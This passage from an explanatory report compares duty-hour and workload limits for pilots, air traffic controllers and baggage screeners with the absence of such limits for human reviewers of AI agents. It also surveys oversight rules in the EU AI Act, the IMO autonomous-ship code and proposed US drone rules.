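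None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late.

### Limits for pilots, controllers and screeners

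Aviation regulators have gone much further. Before the current American rules, pilots could effectively work up to 16 hours a day, and they often spent part of their nine-hour rest travelling to and from hotels, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Congress ordered new rules in 2010, after a 2009 crash near Buffalo killed 50 people.

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, set limits on pilots' duty hours that vary with the body clock. A two-pilot crew that starts in the morning may be on duty for up to 14 hours, but one that starts between midnight and 4 am may be on duty for only nine. Pilots must not fly if they are too tired, and airlines must not let them. When a crew exceeds the limits, the airline has to report the planned and actual hours and the reason, according to a July 2026 notice listed by ARSA (2026).

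| Job | Longest stretch of work | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| US passenger airline pilots, two-pilot crew | 9–14 hours on duty, depending on start time and number of flights | 10 hours before duty, with a chance to sleep for 8; 30 hours off in a row each week |
| US air traffic controllers | 10 hours | At least 8 hours after a full shift; one day off in seven |
| British air traffic controllers | 2 hours at the controls, then a 30-minute break | Normally 12 hours between shifts |
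| EU baggage screeners | Normally 20 minutes of images, then 10 minutes away | General working-time law |
| Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU | No specific limit | General working-time law |

The US Department of Transportation justifies the fatigue rules for pilots by citing the "universality of factors that lead to fatigue". Those factors affect people reviewing AI actions just as they affect pilots, so there is no biological reason to treat reviewers differently. However, a typical approval has much lower stakes than a landing, and regulators weigh costs. The FAA left cargo airlines out of its rules because it judged that the benefits would not justify the expense.

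Limits on hours also wouldn't stop a rested reviewer from facing too many prompts. Air traffic control has a second limit that fits this problem better, the number of aircraft that controllers can be expected to handle in each block of airspace. When traffic threatens to exceed that number, managers can delay or reroute flights. Organizations could similarly make AI agents wait when the review queue grows too long, instead of expecting the reviewer to speed up.

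New rules for people who oversee automated systems mostly describe what those people must be able to do. International regulators adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Under the code, crews, including remote ones, should be able to understand the system's output, verify its decisions and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but the US Coast Guard (2026) notes that it is not mandatory.

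Technical standards may eventually be more specific. A draft European standard on human oversight, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out in July. An international draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), offers voluntary guidance on the same subject. By October, the European Parliament's timeline listed only one finished standard for the AI Act's high-risk rules, on quality management.

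In the United States, proposed rules for drones that fly out of their operators' sight would create a job much like supervising AI agents. According to AirData, a drone software company, a "flight coordinator" would monitor several drones at once and intervene when necessary. The number of drones per coordinator will matter as much as the length of the shift. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still under federal review.
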